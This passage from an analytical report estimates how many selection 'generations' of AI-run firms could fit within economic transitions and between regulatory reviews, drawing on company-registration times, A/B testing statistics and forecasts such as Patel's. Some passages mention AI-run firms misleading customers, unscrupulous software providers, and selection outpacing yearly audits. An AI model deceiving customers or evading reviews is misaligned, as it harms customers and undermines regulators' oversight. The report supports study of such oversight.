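Making variants revocable would let an authority stop every copy of a bad template at once, which would shorten the time between detecting a problem and correcting it. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of instructions, memories and tools. If those records included the date of each copy and its parent, a regulator could calculate the generation time and set the review interval to match. Rana and Singh do not say how many generations between reviews would be too many.

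## Estimated generation counts for fully AI-run firms

A five-year transition would hold five generations of AI-run firms at one a year, 60 at one a month, and about 1,800 at one a day. A new generation every month looks feasible for online firms with many customers, while one every day is realistic only for units inside a larger company. Founding a firm can take less than a day, but finding out whether it is better than its rivals usually takes much longer, and this limits how quickly one generation can follow another.

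### What two forecasts assume about copying

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel forecasts how firms will evolve when all their workers and managers are AI systems able to do almost anything a person can. An owner could copy whole teams whose skills fit together, along with everything they had learned. Patel expects such firms to be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". He does not estimate how many generations that means, and he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

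The forecast assumes nearly perfect copying, but only within one owner's companies. Patel expects firms to protect themselves from rivals mainly through their data and intellectual property, since anyone could obtain capable AI workers. If so, a successful firm's branches would inherit almost everything, while imitators would get much less.

*A brief history of the automated corporation* assumes a looser kind of inheritance, in which new firms draw on pooled experience instead of copying a single parent. It is a fictional history written from the viewpoint of 2041, and explicitly not a prediction. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Slow adopters go out of business during the mid and late 2030s because they can't compete on price, and by 2041 AI runs a clear majority of new companies. Good methods spread through consultancies and management software,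 and the companies with the most data on what works are best placed to found new firms.

More than a hundred monthly generations could fit in the nine years from 2032 to 2041, but in this scenario there might be hardly any generations of direct descent. In some countries, most firms also end up using the same management software, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

Closures don't always remove bad behavior in the scenario either. Small software providers serve firms that want help with unscrupulous work. A provider goes bankrupt when a client is caught breaking the law, but its owners still expected to profit from the venture, so they would have good reason to start another.

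A reader's comment on *Looking back from 2041*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the scenario, suggests that AI may improve so fast that AI-run firms become outdated almost as soon as they become popular. There might then be little time for selection among them, even if each generation were short.

### One giant firm or many small ones

Patel also considers whether many firms would remain to select among. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market is costly. Companies grow larger as coordinating work inside them gets cheaper. A company that could copy any team it needed would have little reason to pay another firm's markup, so a few giants might absorb most of the others.

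Patel doubts that a single company would take over the whole economy. Internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but a company's internal measures of success can drift from what customers want. Profits and losses correct this, though slowly. He suggests a large firm might let its departments compete, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well.

Selection would then act on departments or teams. The company could replace its sales teams every day for a year without any change to the company register. Patel expects shareholders to know as little about what happens inside such a company as they know about companies today, so they would be poorly placed to notice the replacements.

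### Founding a legal firm takes days

The generation time of a tested and copied unit has three parts:

$$\text{generation time} = \text{set-up time} + \text{evaluation time} + \text{copying time}$$

Set-up ends when the unit can make its first sale. Copying time includes the owner's decision to copy the unit and any changes to its instructions.

Registering a company is already quick. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026), founding a corporation costs at least $109. Delaware responds within 24 hours for an extra $50, or within an hour for $1,000. Owners can also pay to close a corporation at similar speed. In Britain, registration costs £100 and usually takes no more than 24 hours, according to *Register a company online*. The European Commission's *EU Inc* describes a proposed company form that entrepreneurs could register anywhere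 in the EU in under 48 hours. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that member states kept a two-day limit in the version they agreed on in October.

A firm also has to be able to take money. Stripe's *Accept payments after incorporating* describes a service that typically incorporates a company in one or two business days, after which the company can accept US card payments. Getting the company's tax number takes another one or two business days if the founder has a US address, phone number and social security number. Otherwise it may take 15 to 25 business days. Arvanaghi (2026), in *The One-Prompt Business*, puts the usual wait for the number at one to two weeks and calls it the main bottleneck. Arvanaghi's company, Meow, offers bank accounts that AI agents can open and operate, but it needs the firm's tax number first.

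It is less clear how much of this an agent can do alone. On May 28, 2026, Arvanaghi announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. Twelve days later, Arvanaghi wrote that fully automated company formation did not exist yet and that Meow was still planning it. The agent platform Naïve has since found another route through doola, a service that lets software request that a company be formed.

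People still have to identify themselves. Stripe asks for a personal identity number, and Meow requires a three-to-five-minute check of a person's documents and face. British law has required company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, with a year's transition period, according to *Verify your identity for Companies House*. Such checks hardly delay a single firm, but if each of a thousand copies needed its own five-minute check, the checks would take more than 80 hours of people's time.

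Delaware may introduce a much slower procedure for firms that an AI agent legally manages. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a committee decides which companies to admit. Its members would include the state's attorney general and the chief justice of its supreme court, who probably could not examine thousands of copies a month. Each company would need enough capital and have to keep a log of its activities. Officials could suspend a company, and the trial would end after 30 months. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill was still a draft in November and would exempt many of the companies' filings from public-records requests. Outsiders might therefore be unable to count the generations.

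A unit inside an existing company needs none of this. Within minutes, the company can give a new team of agents instructions and let them sell through its existing payment account. Replacing a legal firm every day would also be expensive. Founding and dissolving a Delaware corporation with same-day service costs $633 before taxes, so an owner who did this daily would pay about $231,000 a year in fees for each firm in operation.

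### Finding the better firm can take months

Suppose one online shop sells to 2.0% of its visitors and another to 2.2%. The second shop makes 10% more sales per visitor, which could be decisive in a competitive market. But sales vary by chance, so it takes many visitors before the difference becomes clear.

Statisticians usually plan a test so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a rule of thumb for the number of visitors each shop needs:

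$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.002^2} = 78{,}400$$

Here *p* is the share of visitors who buy and *δ* is the difference the owner wants to detect. At 1,000 visitors a day, the test takes 78 days. A slightly more exact formula in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives about 80,700 visitors.

The number of visitors needed depends on the square of the difference, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) also notes, so half the difference takes four times as many visitors. Large differences show up quickly. By the more exact formula, an owner can tell a shop that sells to 1% of its visitors from one that sells to 2% after each has had about 2,300 visitors, which takes less than three days.

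The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Darwinian Competition Among Autonomous Firms*, an unsigned essay that promotes such companies, predicts that owners will identify and close weak firms within days and that selection cycles will shrink from years to weeks, but it includes no calculation. Days may be enough to find a shop that sells half as much as its rivals, but not one that sells 10% less. Once the owner has closed the worst shops, the remaining ones will be more alike, so later rounds will need longer tests.

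The wait can be longer than 78 days, partly because repeat visits by the same person provide less information than visits by different people. Zhou and colleagues report a test that was planned for one week but needed four once they accounted for this. The same correction would extend 78 days to about ten months.

Customers are also limited. If a million people a day shop in a market with 1,000 equally popular firms, each firm gets 1,000 visitors a day and the test takes 78 days. With 10,000 firms, it takes more than two years. An owner who founds more firms to try more variants waits longer for a result, unless they also attract more customers.

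The essay from the Institute for Autonomous Companies acknowledges other limits on speed. Customers may find it inconvenient to switch firms, trust in a brand takes time to build, and physical supply chains cause delays. The essay predicts that evolution will be fastest in purely digital markets where competing products are very similar.

Owners can test variants without founding new firms. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some visitors one version of a page and the rest another. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) report in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that larger companies start more than 100 new test versions every business day. These versions run side by side, so they don't count as 100 generations a day, and each still needs enough visitors for a reliable result.

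### Owners can copy before they are sure

Selection doesn't require statistical certainty. An owner could compare the two shops after one day, copy whichever sold more, and close the other. The better shop would be ahead only 62% of the time, but the owner could repeat the comparison the next day.

The table below assumes the owner compares firms in pairs in this way and tosses a coin if they tie. One firm in 10,000 starts with the better sales method, which turns 2.2% of visitors into buyers instead of 2.0%. Every firm has 1,000 visitors a day, and copying is perfect. The last two columns give the time until half of all firms use the better method, provided it does not die out by chance early on.

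| Length of test | Better firm is ahead | Time to reach half, no set-up | Time to reach half, three weeks of set-up per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62% | 6 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 7 days | 80% | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 30 days | 96% | 13 months | 1.9 years |
| 78 days | 99.7% | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |

When copies need no set-up time, daily tests are by far the fastest, even though the owner copies the wrong firm in 38% of comparisons. Weekly tests are the fastest of the four when each copy takes three weeks to set up. Slow registration therefore gives owners a reason to test firms more carefully. Imperfect copying does too, because short tests lower the level at which gains stop accumulating.

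Acting on small samples can lead firms to copy false successes. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to a company's original web page responded as the company wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to a new page. The publisher reported a 337% improvement. Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of such tests and had never seen a gain anywhere near that size. They calculate that a test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even if a third of all tested changes were real improvements, 63% of the apparent successes from such tests would be false. An owner who founded a hundred firms on the new page would probably have copied a chance result.

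### Growth alone gives about 14 generations

Without closures, as noted earlier, the number of effective generations grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. Growth from a thousand units to a billion gives ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, effective generations, whether the population doubles every month and takes 20 months or doubles every day and takes less than three weeks.

Further generations then require closing many firms. If a million separate AI-run firms had a generation time of one month, their owners would have to found about 33,000 firms a day and close just as many. US employers of all kinds open roughly 3,600 establishments a day. A large company could replace a million internal teams much more easily, because it would only have to stop some programs and start others.

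Owners may not want to close that many units. A firm that makes a modest profit is worth keeping unless its customers or computing power would earn the owner more elsewhere. Turnover could therefore slow once most firms do reasonably well, as it did in the arithmetic market with fines for wrong answers.

### How many generations fit

The table below gives this report's own estimates, calculated by dividing the length of a transition, or of a one-year review interval, by the generation time. The calculation assumes that owners replace the whole population once per generation time and copy every new unit from one that has passed a test.

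| Generation time | 2-year transition | 5-year transition | 10-year transition | Between yearly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 81 days | 9 | 23 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 1 month | 24 | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 day | 730 | about 1,800 | about 3,650 | 365 |

A generation of one year is plausible for firms with premises and staff. After its first five months, it was still unclear whether Andon Market could make a profit. The 81-day row describes an online firm with two days of set-up, 78 days of evaluation and one day for copying. A one-month generation is realistic if firms differ a lot, have many customers, or have owners who accept less certain results. A one-day generation would require internal units, because legal set-up alone usually takes longer than that.

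The last column assumes that each review leads to an immediate correction. An unreliable yearly audit, with the average delay of 21 months calculated earlier, would allow 21 monthly generations or about 640 daily ones.

These counts are upper limits. If only one new firm in five copies a successful parent, a five-year transition with monthly generations includes 12 generations of copying rather than 60. On Polsia, where turnover was fast but nobody reported any copies, the count would be zero.

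### Evaluation time matters most

The next table starts from the 81-day firm and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Generation time | Generations in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 days | 23 |
| No legal set-up | 79 days | 23 |
| Wait 25 business days for a tax number before opening | 116 days | 16 |
| 10,000 visitors a day instead of 1,000 | 11 days | about 170 |
| Better firm sells to 3.0% of visitors instead of 2.2% | 7 days | about 260 |
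| Owner copies after one day of results | 4 days | about 460 |

Removing the legal set-up makes almost no difference to the generation time when the evaluation takes 78 days, but it matters much more when the evaluation is short. With a one-day evaluation, removing the two days of set-up cuts the generation time from four days to two.

The number of generations varies more with the generation time than with the length of the transition. A ten-year transition allows five times as many generations as a two-year one, but daily generations allow 365 times as many as yearly ones. Better forecasts of when AI will take over most business would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. Knowing how long owners run a new AI-run firm before they decide to copy or close it would help more.

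### Enough time for some kinds of change

The table converts the number of generations that selection needs, according to the theory, into calendar time. It assumes 10,000 firms, faithful copying and a lasting advantage.

| Change | Generations | At one per year | At one per month | At one per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait with a 50% advantage spreads from a tenth of firms to half | 5.4 | 5 years | 5 months | 5 days |
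| Trait with a 50% advantage spreads from one firm to half | 23 | 23 years | 2 years | 3 weeks |
| Trait with a 3% advantage spreads from one firm to half | 312 | 312 years | 26 years | 10 months |
| Five parts with a 50% advantage each spread one after another | 230 or more | 230 years | 19 years | 8 months |

With yearly generations, a ten-year transition is long enough for a trait to spread widely only if it is already fairly common and very profitable. With monthly generations, a very profitable trait could spread from a single firm to half of all firms in two years. If a tenth of firms already misled their customers, the practice could spread to half of all firms between two yearly reviews. Selection would still be far too slow to assemble a complicated strategy from random changes.

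With daily generations, every change in the table could happen between two yearly reviews, but a 50% advantage is hard to achieve with one-day tests. In the paired comparisons above, a shop with 10% more sales had an advantage of only about 24% per daily round. A shop with 1% more sales would be ahead 51% of the time, an advantage of about 2.5%. Its method would take about a year to spread from one firm to half of them, and would die out by chance in about 95% of cases. The owner would also need ten million visitors a day to supply 10,000 firms with 1,000 each.

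Imperfect copying would further reduce the value of extra generations. If gains level off because each copy loses a quarter of its parent's lead, firms that copy themselves monthly would get 95% of the possible improvement in less than a year, and those that do so daily would get it in less than two weeks.

Deliberate redesign could be faster. Directed search needed four to six improvement cycles in Lo and Zhao's simulations. At one cycle a month, that would take four to six months, up to half the time between yearly reviews.
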